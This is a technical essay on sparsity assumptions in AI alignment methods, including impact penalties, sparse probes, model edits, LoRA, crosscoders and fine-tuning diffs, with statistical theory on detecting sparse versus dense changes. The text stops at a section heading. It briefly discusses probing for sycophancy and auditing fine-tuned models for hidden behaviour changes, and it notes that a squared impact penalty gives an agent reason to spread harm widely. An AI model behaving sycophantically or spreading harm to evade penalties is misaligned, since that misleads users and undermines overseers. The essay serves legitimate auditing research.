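# Sparsity Assumptions in AI Alignment Methods, from Impact Penalties to Model Diffs

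## Five methods that assume sparsity

A sparsity assumption is the premise that what matters is in a few places out of many. These may be features of the world that an agent disturbs, neurons in a language model, or weights that training altered. Five alignment methods rely on some version of it. Impact penalties reduce an agent's reward in proportion to how much it changes its surroundings. Sparse probes look for a few units in a network that reveal some property of the input. Localized model edits rewrite one part of a network to change one fact or behavior. Parameter-efficient fine-tuning adapts a trained model by adjusting very few parameters. Crosscoders compare two models and list the concepts that only one of them has.

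A person can study twenty neurons but can't read a large language model's billions of weights one by one, so inspection becomes feasible if the safety-relevant part of the model is small. Whether it is small depends heavily on the units used to describe the model.

### Counting nonzero entries

A vector is a list of numbers. It is sparse if nearly all of its entries are zero or negligible, and dense otherwise. The L0 count is the number of nonzero entries, and the L1 norm is the sum of their absolute values. The vector (0, 0, 5, 0) has an L0 of 1 and an L1 of 5. The vector (1, −1, 2, 1) also has an L1 of 5, but its L0 is 4.

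L0 matches the everyday meaning of "sparse" but works poorly in practice, as Hurley and Rickard (2008) explain in *Comparing Measures of Sparsity*. Adding 0.001 to every entry of (0, 0, 5, 0) raises L0 from 1 to 4, although the vector has barely changed. Ignoring entries below a threshold can avoid this, but the result then depends on the threshold. L0 also gives an optimizer no useful gradient, because shrinking an entry from 0.30 to 0.29 doesn't change the count.

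Unlike L0, L1 falls whenever an entry shrinks, so it usually stands in for L0 during training. But shrinking every entry lowers L1 without making the vector any sparser. The vector (0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) has an L1 of only 0.4, even though it is fully dense. Hurley and Rickard compared fifteen measures of sparsity against six criteria, one of which is that scaling a vector should not change its sparsity. Only the Gini index, which is also used to measure income inequality, met all six. It is 0.75 for (0, 0, 5, 0) and 0 for any vector of four equal entries. The methods below nonetheless use L0 and L1.

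### The choice of basis

A basis is the set of axes along which one measures a vector. The vector (2, 0, 0, 0) has coordinates (1, 1, 1, 1) in the basis made up of the perpendicular unit vectors (½, ½, ½, ½), (½, −½, ½, −½), (½, ½, −½, −½) and (½, −½, −½, ½). Its length is still 2, but its L0 rises from 1 to 4 and its L1 from 2 to 4. "Sparse" is therefore an incomplete description unless the basis is specified. A search for a few large entries in the wrong basis will give a dense result even when the underlying structure is as sparse as possible in another basis.

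### Sparse and low rank

A network's weights are arranged in matrices, and people often confuse sparse matrices with low-rank ones. The rank of a matrix is its maximum number of linearly independent rows.

```
A =  1   2   3   4        B =  5   0   0   0
     2   4   6   8             0   2   0   0
     3   6   9  12             0   0   7   0
     4   8  12  16             0   0   0   1
```

Every row of A is a multiple of its top row, so A has rank one, yet it has no zeros. B is three-quarters zeros and has rank four, the highest possible for its size. A 1,000-by-1,000 diagonal matrix is 99.9% zeros and can still have full rank, while a rank-one matrix of that size can have a million nonzero entries, all determined by two lists of 1,000 numbers.

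A matrix can also be both sparse and low-rank. *Rank-Sparsity Incoherence for Matrix Decomposition* (Chandrasekaran, Sanghavi and colleagues, 2009) gives the example of a matrix with one nonzero entry, which is as sparse and as low in rank as a nonzero matrix can be. The paper also shows that a low-rank matrix whose rows and columns do not line up closely with the coordinate axes cannot be very sparse. Low rank is a kind of sparsity in a different basis. A matrix's singular values give the strengths of the independent directions that make it up, and a low-rank matrix has few nonzero singular values. Rotating the axes can change how many zeros a matrix has but does not change its rank.

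### Concepts as directions

A language model passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector of numbers, called an activation, for each word or piece of a word. In a transformer, the standard architecture, the layers read from and add to a running total called the residual stream. Blocks called MLPs (multi-layer perceptrons) compute an intermediate vector whose entries are the neurons. Each neuron passes its value through a nonlinear function such as ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero.

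Much interpretability research assumes that a concept corresponds to a direction in activation space. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes an activation as a weighted sum of concept directions, where each weight is the strength of that concept in the current input. The classic evidence comes from word embeddings, which represent words as vectors. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives roughly the vector for "queen".

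These directions need not line up with single neurons. In the residual stream there is no reason to expect them to, because one could apply an invertible linear transformation to every word embedding, undo it in the weights that follow, and get a model that behaves identically but uses different coordinates. In MLP layers, the nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, which singles out the neurons' axes as what Elhage and colleagues call a privileged basis. This encourages concepts to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

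The linear picture itself has exceptions. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), lists concepts that lie along curved surfaces or spread over several interacting subspaces, and treats linearity as an approximation that holds in some settings.

### Superposition

A space with 1,000 dimensions has room for only 1,000 mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably represents many more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that networks store more concepts than they have dimensions by letting the concepts' directions overlap. The overlap can be small, since the number of *almost* perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension, but reading off one concept still picks up traces of the others.

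Superposition loses little information when concepts are rare. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li et al., 2026) works through the smallest case, in which one number stores two concepts. The number is +1 when only concept A is present, −1 when only B is, and 0 when neither is. A ReLU can then recover each concept from the sign. This fails when both are present, because they cancel to 0, the same value as when neither is. If each concept independently occurs on 1% of inputs, both occur together on one input in 10,000, and the ReLU readout explains about 99% of the variation in each concept. If each occurs on half of inputs, the same readout does no better than a constant guess. The best *linear* readout explains only half the variation however rare the concepts are, so a linear probe can score poorly on a concept that the activation does encode.

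Trained networks find such arrangements, at least small ones. Elhage and colleagues trained toy models to represent five concepts of varying importance in two dimensions. When the concepts were dense, the models gave the two most important ones a dimension each and dropped the other three. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the models stored four as two pairs of opposites. At 90%, they stored all five as a pentagon. The researchers assumed this rarity when they made their synthetic data, reasoning that most positions in an image contain no dog's head and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King.

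Superposition remains a hypothesis for large language models. The usual sign of it is polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated concepts, but neurons can be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two concepts lie along perpendicular directions at 45° to the axes of two neurons, both neurons respond to both concepts. The concepts don't overlap in this case, and the neurons are polysemantic only because the concept directions don't align with the neuron axes.

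### Sparse autoencoders

If activations are sums of a few directions out of a large stock, one can try to recover the stock. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that researchers train for this purpose on another model's activations. For an activation h, an encoder computes a much longer vector z, and a decoder multiplies z by a learned dictionary D of directions to produce an approximation of h. Each entry of z, together with its direction, is a latent. In the standard version that Barez and colleagues describe, training minimizes

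‖h − Dz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the left-hand term is the reconstruction error, the right-hand term is the L1 norm of z, and λ sets the balance between them.

An SAE could lower the L1 penalty without changing its reconstruction by halving every entry of z and doubling the length of every direction. Designers therefore usually fix the length of each direction at one. The penalty still shrinks the values of latents that should be strong. Top-k SAEs avoid this shrinkage by keeping the k largest entries of z and setting the rest to zero, which limits L0 directly. Typical values of k range from 32 to about 150.

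The activation h is dense, and only its description in terms of latents is sparse. Because the training objective forces that sparsity, an SAE will return a sparse code for almost anything, so a sparse code is no evidence that the model computes with a few concepts at a time. Better evidence would be a low reconstruction error or a predictable change in behavior after an intervention on a latent. High scores on other common evaluations can mislead. Shi and colleagues cite experiments in which SAEs whose directions had barely moved from their random starting points scored close to fully trained ones on several of these evaluations.

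Work on sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, shows how much the basis matters. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained linear probes for sycophancy on both SAE latents and the raw residual stream. The probe on the latents had a few large weights and the rest near zero, while no weight stood out in the probe on the residual stream. One could therefore report the same behavior as sparse or dense, depending on the probe. However, the probe on the latents was less accurate, which suggests that the sparse description lost some of the signal.

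### The fine-tuning diff

Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model, and many of the behaviors that worry alignment researchers arise at this stage. The fine-tuning diff is the difference between the model before and after fine-tuning. Researchers can measure it in the weights, by subtracting the old weights from the new, or in the activations, by running both models on the same text and comparing the results. They call the general practice model diffing.

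*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) defines the sparsity of a weight update as the share of weights left unchanged, so a run that alters 200 weights out of 1,000 has a sparsity of 80%. The paper compares released models before and after reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good outputs, and finds that between 68.5% and 96% of the weights were unchanged. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains on example answers, left only 6% to 15% unchanged. The reinforcement learning updates that were checked for rank averaged over 99% of the maximum rank, which makes them more like matrix B than matrix A. A sparse update also doesn't make the model sparse, because a dense network is still dense after a tenth of its weights change.

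No training objective forced these updates to be sparse, so this is a rare case in which researchers observed sparsity rather than imposed it. The number of weights counted as changed still depends on a threshold. Models commonly run in BF16, a 16-bit number format in which a weight changes only if the update exceeds roughly 1/256 of the weight's size. For a weight of 0.02, that threshold is about 0.00008, while a typical reinforcement learning step is about 0.000003. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, found that about 99% of weights received a nonzero gradient at each step, but about 99% kept the same BF16 value afterward. The changes lost to rounding stay in a 32-bit master copy and may add up to a visible change later. In 32-bit numbers, the update can be nearly dense, according to *SparseRL-Sync*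 (2026). Much of the sparsity therefore comes from rounding, although a model that runs in BF16 does behave according to the rounded weights.

### Where each method puts the sparsity

An impact penalty concerns the world outside the model. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, write the general form as

R = R_spec − λ · d(s, b)

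where R_spec is the reward the designer wrote down, s is the current state of the world, b is a baseline such as the state that would have followed had the agent done nothing, d measures the distance between the two, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. A designer can say what a cleaning robot should accomplish but cannot list everything it should leave alone. The penalty fills that gap on the assumption that people have already arranged their surroundings to suit themselves, so that most changes beyond the task are unwelcome.

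Impact penalties assume that a good plan changes few things that people care about. One well-known penalty, attainable utility preservation, averages the absolute changes in how well the agent could pursue each of a set of other goals. Up to a constant, this is an L1 norm in a basis of goals. The basis needs to be chosen as carefully here as it does inside a network. Even walking around may eventually alter the weather, so every action has a dense effect in a fine-grained description of the world. Lindner and colleagues discuss an earlier proposal to use coarser features, but object that a chaotic change can be large enough to show up in those too.

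Sparse probes work on activations. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) trains classifiers that may use at most k neurons to detect a property of the text, such as whether it is French. The method imposes this limit, so the evidence about sparsity comes from how accuracy changes as k grows. If one neuron is enough, the model appears to have a neuron dedicated to the property; if accuracy keeps rising as k reaches the hundreds, the property is spread across many neurons. The paper probes MLP neurons because they form a privileged basis. Exhaustive search takes a lot of compute even for small k, since a layer of 4,096 neurons contains more than 11 billion sets of three, so researchers mostly rank neurons by some score instead.

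Localized edits assume that a fact or behavior is stored in a small part of the network. They assume sparsity in the basis of the architecture's components, such as MLP blocks. In causal tracing, researchers intervene on activations at different points in the network and measure how the model's recall of a fact changes. Editing methods such as ROME and MEMIT then modify the weights of MLP blocks that the tracing identifies. Barez and colleagues warn that transformers can store the same information redundantly, so a component with a strong causal effect may be only a small part of the mechanism.

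LoRA (low-rank adaptation), the best-known kind of parameter-efficient fine-tuning, trains a small low-rank addition to a model's weight matrices. Like matrix A, this update has few independent directions but may have no zero entries. It is sparse only in the sense that most of its singular values are zero.

A crosscoder extends the SAE to two models, using one shared list of latents but a separate set of directions for each model. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes the usual score for telling whether a latent is shared or specific to one model, which is the length of the latent's direction in the base model divided by the sum of its lengths in both models. A score near 0.5 means the latent is shared, near 1 means it belongs only to the base model, and near 0 means it is new in the fine-tuned model. The training objective forces few latents to be active on any input, but expecting only a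 few latents to be new is a further assumption. A bias toward shared latents can make this assumption seem more accurate than it is, and *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) reports that standard crosscoders have this bias.

| Method | What is said to be sparse | In which basis | Observed, assumed or forced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impact penalty | Changes to the world beyond the task | Features or goals that the designer picks | Assumed of good behavior; the penalty pushes the agent toward small changes |
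| Sparse probe | Units needed to predict a property | Usually MLP neurons, sometimes SAE latents | Limit of k units forced; accuracy at small k observed |
| Localized edit | Parts of the network that hold a fact or behavior | Layers, MLP blocks and token positions | Assumed; causal tests then select the site |
| Parameter-efficient fine-tuning (LoRA) | Independent directions in the weight change | Singular values of each update | Forced by the form of the update |
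| Crosscoder | Latents active on an input; latents that only one model has | A learned dictionary that both models share | Few active latents forced by the objective; few new latents assumed |

### Three claims that people run together

"The model is sparse" can mean that few things are active on an input, that a behavior is located in few parts of the model, or that training changed few things. Evidence for one of these claims is weak evidence for the others.

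An SAE can activate few latents on each input and still use a very large number overall. An SAE with 32,000 latents and 50 active per word may use all 32,000 over a long enough text, and a broad behavior such as deception could involve a different 50 each time. A single active latent also doesn't identify a specific place in the network, since its direction may involve every neuron in the layer.

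Finding a few neurons that predict a behavior well is not enough to show where a model produces that behavior. *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (2026) re-examines small sets of neurons that earlier work had linked to hallucination, a model's production of false statements. The neurons did predict hallucination on several models and datasets. But in the three settings that used Gemma 3 4B, 19 of the 22 selected neurons correlated strongly (above 0.7) with other neurons, and resampling the data changed which neurons were selected. Other neurons might have predicted hallucination about as well, so the selected set does not identify a unique location.

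The assumption that training changes few weights is a claim about the diff, and those changes may be spread throughout the model. The reinforcement learning updates that Mukherjee and colleagues measured were sparse to a similar degree in nearly every weight matrix of every layer. An auditor who knows that 80% of the weights did not change therefore still does not know where to look. The size of a diff is also a poor guide to how often its effects appear. Many neurons add a constant, called a bias, to their input. Changing one bias gives a diff with an L0 of 1, the sparsest possible change, but it shifts the input to that neuron's nonlinear function every time the model runs.

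## Mathematical results on sparse and dense change

A fine-tuning diff is a long list of differences, most of them small and some of them perhaps noise. Statisticians have long studied similar lists, usually of differences in genes or economic indicators. In their theorems, detecting that something changed and locating what changed are separate problems. With limited data, locating a change generally requires it to be sparse, while detecting it does not. However, a test that is good at detecting sparse changes can miss a dense one almost entirely, and vice versa.

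### The lasso and soft thresholding

Suppose n measurements, collected in a vector y, depend on p candidate causes through y = Xβ + noise. Each column of the matrix X belongs to one candidate, and β lists the sizes of their effects. If p is larger than n, infinitely many versions of β fit the data perfectly, so one needs a further rule for choosing among them. The lasso, which Robert Tibshirani proposed in 1996, picks the β that minimizes

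½‖y − Xβ‖² + λ‖β‖₁

The lasso objective is nearly that of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), with y in place of the activation h and X in place of the dictionary D. But the lasso takes X as given, while an SAE also has to learn D.

The effect of the penalty is easiest to see with a single measurement y of a single effect. Tibshirani and Wasserman, in *A Closer Look at Sparse Regression*, show that the L1 penalty then gives the soft-thresholding rule:

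```
estimate =  y − λ   if y > λ
            0       if −λ ≤ y ≤ λ
            y + λ   if y < −λ
```

With λ = 1, the L0, L1 and squared (L2) penalties turn the same measurements into quite different estimates:

| Measured value | L0 penalty | L1 penalty (lasso) | Squared penalty (ridge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3.0 | 3.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| −1.5 | −1.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0 | 0.27 |

The L0 penalty either leaves a value unchanged or sets it to zero. The lasso also sets small values to zero, but it shrinks the rest toward zero by λ, which top-k SAEs avoid. Ridge regression shrinks every value and never produces an exact zero. The lasso is popular because it is easier to compute than the L0 penalty, under which finding the best β is NP-hard. A penalty that sums |β|^q produces exact zeros only if q is at most 1, and it gives a convex problem, in which any local minimum is also global, only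 if q is at least 1. Only the lasso's L1 penalty, where q = 1, has both properties.

Soft thresholding uses only the measured value, so it zeroes a small real effect as readily as noise of the same size. A zero from the lasso means the effect was too small to keep at this λ. λ has to grow with the number of candidates, because the largest of many noise values is larger than the largest of a few. For noise with a standard deviation of 1, λ is usually set on the scale of √(2 log p), which is about 4.3 for 10,000 candidates. If the columns of X are perpendicular and of unit length, the lasso applies soft thresholding to each coordinate separately. If all 10,000 effects were real and equal to 0.25, the lasso would then keep fewer than one of them on average at that λ.

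### When sparse recovery works

Let s be the number of nonzero entries in β. If the columns of X are sufficiently distinct, the error of the lasso's estimate β̂ satisfies, up to a constant factor,

‖β̂ − β‖² ≲ s log p / (n φ²)

where φ measures how distinct the columns are. The number of measurements therefore has to be large compared with s log p. For 10 real effects among 10,000 candidates, s log p is about 92, so a sample much smaller than 10,000 can be enough. For 5,000 real effects it is about 46,000, and the guarantee is useless unless there are several times as many measurements as unknowns.

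*Statistical Learning with Sparsity* (Hastie, Tibshirani and Wainwright, 2015) describes a case where assuming sparsity works very well. Nearly every pixel of a one-megapixel photograph is nonzero, but most coefficients are close to zero in a wavelet basis, which describes an image by its variations at different scales. Keeping the largest 25,000 coefficients gives an excellent reconstruction, and 96,000 suitable measurements are enough to recover the image. Engineers knew beforehand that wavelets were a good basis for images.

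The requirement on the columns is that no nearly sparse combination of them almost cancels out. In symbols,

‖Xv‖² / n ≥ φ²‖v‖²

for every vector v that has most of its weight on some s entries (the L1 norm of the other entries may be at most three times that of those s). Without this restricted eigenvalue condition, two quite different sparse answers could produce almost the same data.

Naming exactly the right nonzero entries takes more. Let S be the set of real causes and X_S their columns. For every irrelevant column X_j, the mutual incoherence condition requires

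‖(X_SᵀX_S)⁻¹X_SᵀX_j‖₁ ≤ 1 − γ

for some positive γ. This means that if one reconstructs an irrelevant column as well as possible from the real ones, the absolute values of the coefficients must add up to less than 1.

Suppose two real causes have perpendicular columns of unit length, and an irrelevant unit-length column has a correlation of 0.6 with each. The coefficients add up to 1.2, so the condition fails. If both causes are present with strength 1, the data have an inner product of 1 with each real column and 1.2 with the irrelevant one. As λ falls from a high value, the lasso first selects the column with the largest inner product, which here is the irrelevant one. In a language model, the real causes might be "French" and "legal text", and the irrelevant column might be a direction for "French contracts".

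The theorem also assumes a minimum signal condition, which requires every real effect to exceed a threshold proportional to λ. The theorem therefore does not cover cases with smaller real effects.

Tibshirani and Wasserman write that the restricted eigenvalue condition is "unlikely to hold in any real problem" and that nobody can check it. They find the conditions for selecting the right entries even less believable. Prediction requires much weaker assumptions, and the lasso's prediction error is at most on the order of ‖β‖₁√(log p / n) even when columns are strongly correlated. If two columns are nearly identical, the lasso can select the wrong one and still predict well. The unstable sets of hallucination neurons described above fit this pattern.

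### The bet on sparsity

Usually nobody knows beforehand whether the truth is sparse. Hastie, Tibshirani and Friedman argued in their 2001 textbook *The Elements of Statistical Learning* for acting as if it were. Their "bet on sparsity" is to choose methods that work on sparse problems, on the grounds that no method works on dense ones.

Hastie and colleagues explain the bet on sparsity in terms of the amount of data per parameter. One of their datasets has 4,718 gene measurements for each of 349 cancer patients, or about one patient for every 14 genes. That is too little data for any method to estimate all the effects if every gene matters, but if only a few do, the lasso may succeed even when we don't know in advance which ones. Their lasso classifier sorted the patients into 15 cancer types using only 254 genes and made errors on about 10% of them, while a standard classifier that used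 every gene made errors on 13%. This better prediction doesn't show that the other 4,464 genes are irrelevant, since the lasso may have dropped many that carry the same information as the ones it kept.

The statistician Andrew Gelman asked in a 2013 blog post what the bet on sparsity means if the truth is dense. In the social science problems he works on, he believes that no effect is exactly zero and that effect sizes form a continuum. If there were instead a few large effects and many tiny ones, a sparse model could still be an excellent approximation. He answered that when the truth is dense, there is no short list of effects to recover, so failing to recover one is no great loss. He still finds sparse models useful because they can be faster to compute, easier to understand and more stable.

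Readers of the post disagreed about how often the world is like this. One argued that many supposedly nonzero effects would be close enough to zero to ignore. Another, Brendan O'Connor, had tried both L1 and squared penalties on text classification and found that the squared penalty often predicted better.

Gelman's answer is less comforting for someone auditing a model, who may not need a list of changed neurons but still needs to know whether the model has changed. The premise that no method works on dense problems applies to estimating thousands of separate effects, not to detecting whether the model has changed at all.

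### Detecting a change without locating it

Suppose 10,000 coordinates are each measured with independent noise of standard deviation 1. If nothing has changed, every true value is zero. One can test this by summing the squared measurements, which is the idea behind the analysis of variance (ANOVA), or by looking only at the largest absolute value.

With noise alone, the sum of squares averages 10,000 and has a standard deviation of √20,000, or about 141. If every coordinate shifts by 0.25, the sum rises by 10,000 × 0.0625 = 625 on average, which is 4.4 standard deviations. But the largest of 10,000 noise values is already around 4, so adding 0.25 to it makes little difference.

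If instead three coordinates shift by 6 and the rest stay put, the sum rises by only 3 × 36 = 108, or 0.76 standard deviations, which is well within the normal range. The largest value, however, is now likely to be 6 or more, far beyond what noise produces. With both tests set to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, the chances of detection are roughly these:

| Change | Summed test | Largest-coordinate test |
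|---|---|---|
| All 10,000 coordinates shift by 0.25 | Over 99% | 9% |
| Three coordinates shift by 6 | 19% | Over 99.9% |

*Global Testing Under Sparse Alternatives* (Arias-Castro, Candès and Plan, 2011) shows how the better test depends on the number of nonzero coefficients, s, out of p. When s is at least √p, the summed test is essentially optimal. If the nonzero coefficients have size A, it succeeds when A²s/√p is large, and no test can succeed when that quantity is close to zero. When s is below √p, tests that look for unusually large values do better, but the largest-coordinate test is optimal only when s is at most p^(1/4). For p = 10,000, these thresholds are 100 and 10 nonzero coefficients. To detect a single large effect at that p, the summed test needs it to be on the order of p^(1/4), or 10, while the largest-coordinate test needs only about 4.3.

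When between 10 and 100 coefficients are nonzero, the best test is higher criticism. For each of many thresholds, it compares the number of measurements beyond the threshold with the number expected from noise alone. Noise puts about 27 of 10,000 measurements beyond 3, with a standard deviation of about 5. If 45 are beyond 3, something has probably changed, even if none of the 45 is remarkable by itself. Higher criticism works for every a above 1/2, and in simulations by Arias-Castro and colleagues with up to 100,000 coefficients, it was competitive at every sparsity level tested.

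In this middle range, higher criticism can detect some changes that the largest-coordinate test can't. For 30 nonzero coefficients out of 10,000, the formulas put the smallest detectable effect at about 1.55 for higher criticism and 1.68 for the largest coordinate. Arias-Castro and colleagues prove that, for effects in this narrow window and large p, the largest measurement almost certainly belongs to a coordinate that has not changed. An auditor who ranked neurons by how much they moved and read only the top of the list would be studying noise, although the list as a whole contains good evidence of a change.

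Detecting a dense change depends on knowing the noise level. A shift of 0.25 in every coordinate raises the sum of squares by 6.25%, but noise with a standard deviation of 1.03 instead of 1 would raise it by about as much. The same 3% error would hardly affect the search for three shifts of 6. In *Detection boundary in sparse regression*, Ingster, Tsybakov and Verzelen (2010) proved a related result for regression with normally distributed predictors and k nonzero coefficients, in the range where a is above 1/2. When k log p is much smaller than √n, not knowing the noise level does not make detection harder. When it is much larger, the signal has to be far stronger than if the noise level were known before any test can detect it.

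The change in the first example is dense in the original coordinates, but it would be sparse in a basis with one axis pointing along it. The change has length 25 (0.25 × √10,000), so that coordinate alone would move by 25. Independent normal noise has the same distribution along any set of perpendicular axes, so the largest-coordinate test would almost certainly detect the change. The summed test gives 4.4 standard deviations in any perpendicular axes, because rotation does not alter the sum of squares. It is a reasonable default for an auditor who doesn't know which basis to use, but a correct guess at the direction would make the change much easier to detect.

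### The illusion of sparsity

Giannone, Lenza and Primiceri (2017), in *Economic Predictions with Big Data*, built a model that can be sparse or dense, depending on the data. Each coefficient is nonzero with probability q, and the nonzero coefficients come from a normal distribution. Both q and the width of that distribution are estimated from the data. The model is sparse when q is near 0 and becomes ridge regression on all the predictors when q is 1. They gave q a uniform prior and fitted the model to six well-known economic datasets.

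Only one of the six datasets, on murder rates in US states, was clearly sparse. The model included the square of income 65% of the time and hardly ever used most of the other 283 controls. The data on economic growth in 90 countries and the data on court rulings about government seizures of property both favored using every predictor. Data on the returns of US stocks over Treasury bills were nearly uninformative about q.

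US industrial production was an intermediate case. The best q was about 0.23, or 30 of the 130 predictors, but there was almost no evidence about which 30. When Giannone and colleagues looked only at models with a very low q, some predictors stood out and others dropped away. The prior produced much of this pattern, but a researcher who had insisted on a small model from the start would have mistaken it for a discovery. Apart from the murder data, small models tended to predict new observations less well, and choosing a single small model was usually worse than averaging over many.

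They checked the method on artificial data with 100 predictors and 200 observations. When all 100 predictors mattered, the lasso selected far fewer, because it set many small coefficients to zero even though their combined effect was substantial. The new method generally recovered the right proportion of relevant predictors, including when the nonzero coefficients did not follow a normal distribution. But when the predictors together explained only 5% of the variation, it also tended to produce a sparse model, so a dense model can look sparse because the signal is weak. It sometimes produced a dense model when only a few predictors mattered, if many irrelevant predictors could together reproduce those few almost exactly.

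A sparse probe or a crosscoder is more like the lasso in these comparisons than the model with a free q, since researchers usually fix its sparsity before they see the result. The economic study suggests that a fairer test would fit a dense but regularized alternative to the same data and compare the two on new examples. The basis also has to be fixed in advance because, as Giannone and colleagues point out, one can always construct a rotated set of predictors after the fact in which the model is sparse.

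### Sparse mechanism shift

Research on causality offers a reason to expect sparse change in one particular kind of basis. Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Causal Representation Learning*, describe a system by its mechanisms, each of which determines one variable from its direct causes. The probability of everything together is then the product

P(X₁, …, Xₙ) = ∏ P(Xᵢ | direct causes of Xᵢ)

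Their sparse mechanism shift hypothesis is that a small change in the distribution usually alters only some of these factors. It follows from the idea that mechanisms are independent, so changing one does not change the others.

Their example is the altitude and temperature of weather stations in Austria and Switzerland. The two countries have different proportions of high and low stations, but altitude affects temperature in much the same way in both. Suppose that 50% of stations are high in one country and 80% in the other, that 90% of high stations are cold, and that 20% of low stations are. One can describe each country by starting from altitude, which is the cause, or from temperature:

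| Description | Probability | Country 1 | Country 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | High | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Causal | Cold, if high | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Causal | Cold, if low | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Non-causal | Cold | 0.55 | 0.76 |
| Non-causal | High, if cold | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Non-causal | High, if warm | 0.11 | 0.33 |

Both descriptions are complete and correct. The difference between the countries is one number in the causal description and all three in the other.

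Perry, von Kügelgen and Schölkopf (2022), in *Causal Discovery in Heterogeneous Environments Under the Sparse Mechanism Shift Hypothesis*, prove that with one cause and one effect, a change in either mechanism changes both factors of the non-causal description. One can therefore identify the cause by preferring the description in which fewer factors change. With more variables, they count how many factors of each candidate graph change between every pair of environments, and the true causal graph has the lowest count. Given enough environments that differ sparsely, it is very probably the only graph with that count. If every mechanism changes at once, the comparison gives no information about direction. Pooling many environments can create the same problem, because each may alter a different mechanism, so Perry and colleagues compare them two at a time.

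The proofs assume that the causal graph is the same in every environment, that no hidden common cause acts within an environment, and that effects do not cancel exactly and hide a dependence. The definition of "sparse" is also weak. It requires only that at least one mechanism changes and at least one does not, so a shift in 9,999 of 10,000 mechanisms would qualify. Users of crosscoders hope for far sparser change, with only a few new latents.

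The hypothesis gives a coherent account of how fine-tuning could be sparse in one description and dense in another. Training might change one thing, such as the conditions under which a model refuses a request, and still change thousands of neurons. But someone would have to find the variables in which that is one change, and Schölkopf and colleagues regard learning causal variables from raw data as a central open problem. Mechanisms are also less likely to be independent inside a network than in the weather. The number of mountains in a country does not affect how air cools with height, whereas gradient descent computes the updates to all of a model's trainable weights from the same loss.

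### What the theorems require of a network

The recovery theorems assume the directions are already known, so they do not cover how an SAE learns its dictionary. They also require directions with little overlap, which is hard to achieve under superposition. The results of Arias-Castro and colleagues hold if the correlations between most pairs of directions shrink roughly in proportion to 1/√p as the number of directions p grows, but in a layer of fixed width the correlations can't keep shrinking. For example, if a layer with 4,096 dimensions contains 8,192 directions, at least one pair must have a correlation of 0.011 or more. That minimum is low, but the directions for related concepts may overlap much more.

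Noise is harder to translate to language models. In the theorems, it is random, independent across measurements and usually of known size. The difference between two language models run on the same text can be exactly repeatable, with no measurement noise. An auditor would want to treat the harmless part of that difference, such as a general shift in tone, as noise, but this part is neither independent across neurons nor of known size. Comparing the model with a copy fine-tuned on innocuous data might give an estimate of its size. As the 3% example shows, the estimate would need to be very accurate to support a claim about a dense change.

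When directions are correlated, the theorems showing that a test will succeed also assume that the real effects have random locations and signs, so they rarely cancel. Training instead makes changes wherever they reduce the loss, and some of these may cancel in the measurements an auditor takes.

All of these results concern the numerical size of a change, which can be a poor measure of how dangerous the change is. A model that behaves differently on one prompt in 10,000 may show almost no average change on ordinary text, so a test that averages over such text could rank a harmless formatting change as much larger.

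## Penalties on side effects in simulated worlds

An impact penalty reduces everything an agent changes to a single number, so its designer has to decide how to weigh one large change against many small ones. Researchers have mostly tested these penalties in simulated worlds, where they can rerun an episode without the agent to see what it changed. The penalties assume that a task needs few changes to a world that is mostly fine as it is. Penalties that count changed features have worked moderately well in static worlds but failed badly in worlds that change on their own. Penalties on lost options have done better. One of them worked with a single automatically generated goal, which makes sense only if damage is dense in a basis of goals, meaning that it affects most of them at once.

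### Baseline, deviation and weight

An impact penalty reduces the task reward by λ · d(s, b), the weighted deviation of the state s from a baseline b. In *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018) explain λ with a vase and an omelette. An agent crossing a room can avoid a vase by taking a slightly longer path, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. Suppose that walking through the vase saves time worth 1 point, a three-egg omelette earns 50, and each broken object adds 1 to the deviation. Any λ between 1 and about 16 then protects the vase and still permits the omelette.

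Three baselines are common. The starting-state baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. The inaction baseline is the world as it would be now if the agent had never acted. The stepwise inaction baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had done nothing at only the latest step.

The deviation measure determines what counts as a big change. Depending on the measure, a plan that breaks a vase, which changes one variable by 1, can count as a bigger or smaller change than a plan that shifts 1,000 variables by 0.01 each.

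| Measure | One vase | 1,000 small shifts | Which is worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 1 | 1,000 | The shifts |
| L1 | 1 | 10 | The shifts |
| Sum of squares | 1 | 0.1 | The vase |
| Largest single change | 1 | 0.01 | The vase |

None of these answers is right in general. If the shifts are 1,000 chairs nudged by a centimeter, the vase matters more. If they are 1,000 wells that each lose 1% of their water, the L1 total, equivalent to emptying ten wells, seems about right. Tests for a change in a model that sum over coordinates disagree in a similar way about many small effects with tests that use only the largest coordinate.

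The measure also affects what kind of damage an agent prefers. Under a squared penalty, spreading a change of 1 evenly over 1,000 variables reduces the penalty from 1 to 0.001, so the agent has a reason to spread harm widely. Under L0, further damage to a variable that has already changed adds no penalty. L1 gives the same penalty whether a change is spread out or concentrated.

### Billions of variables at once

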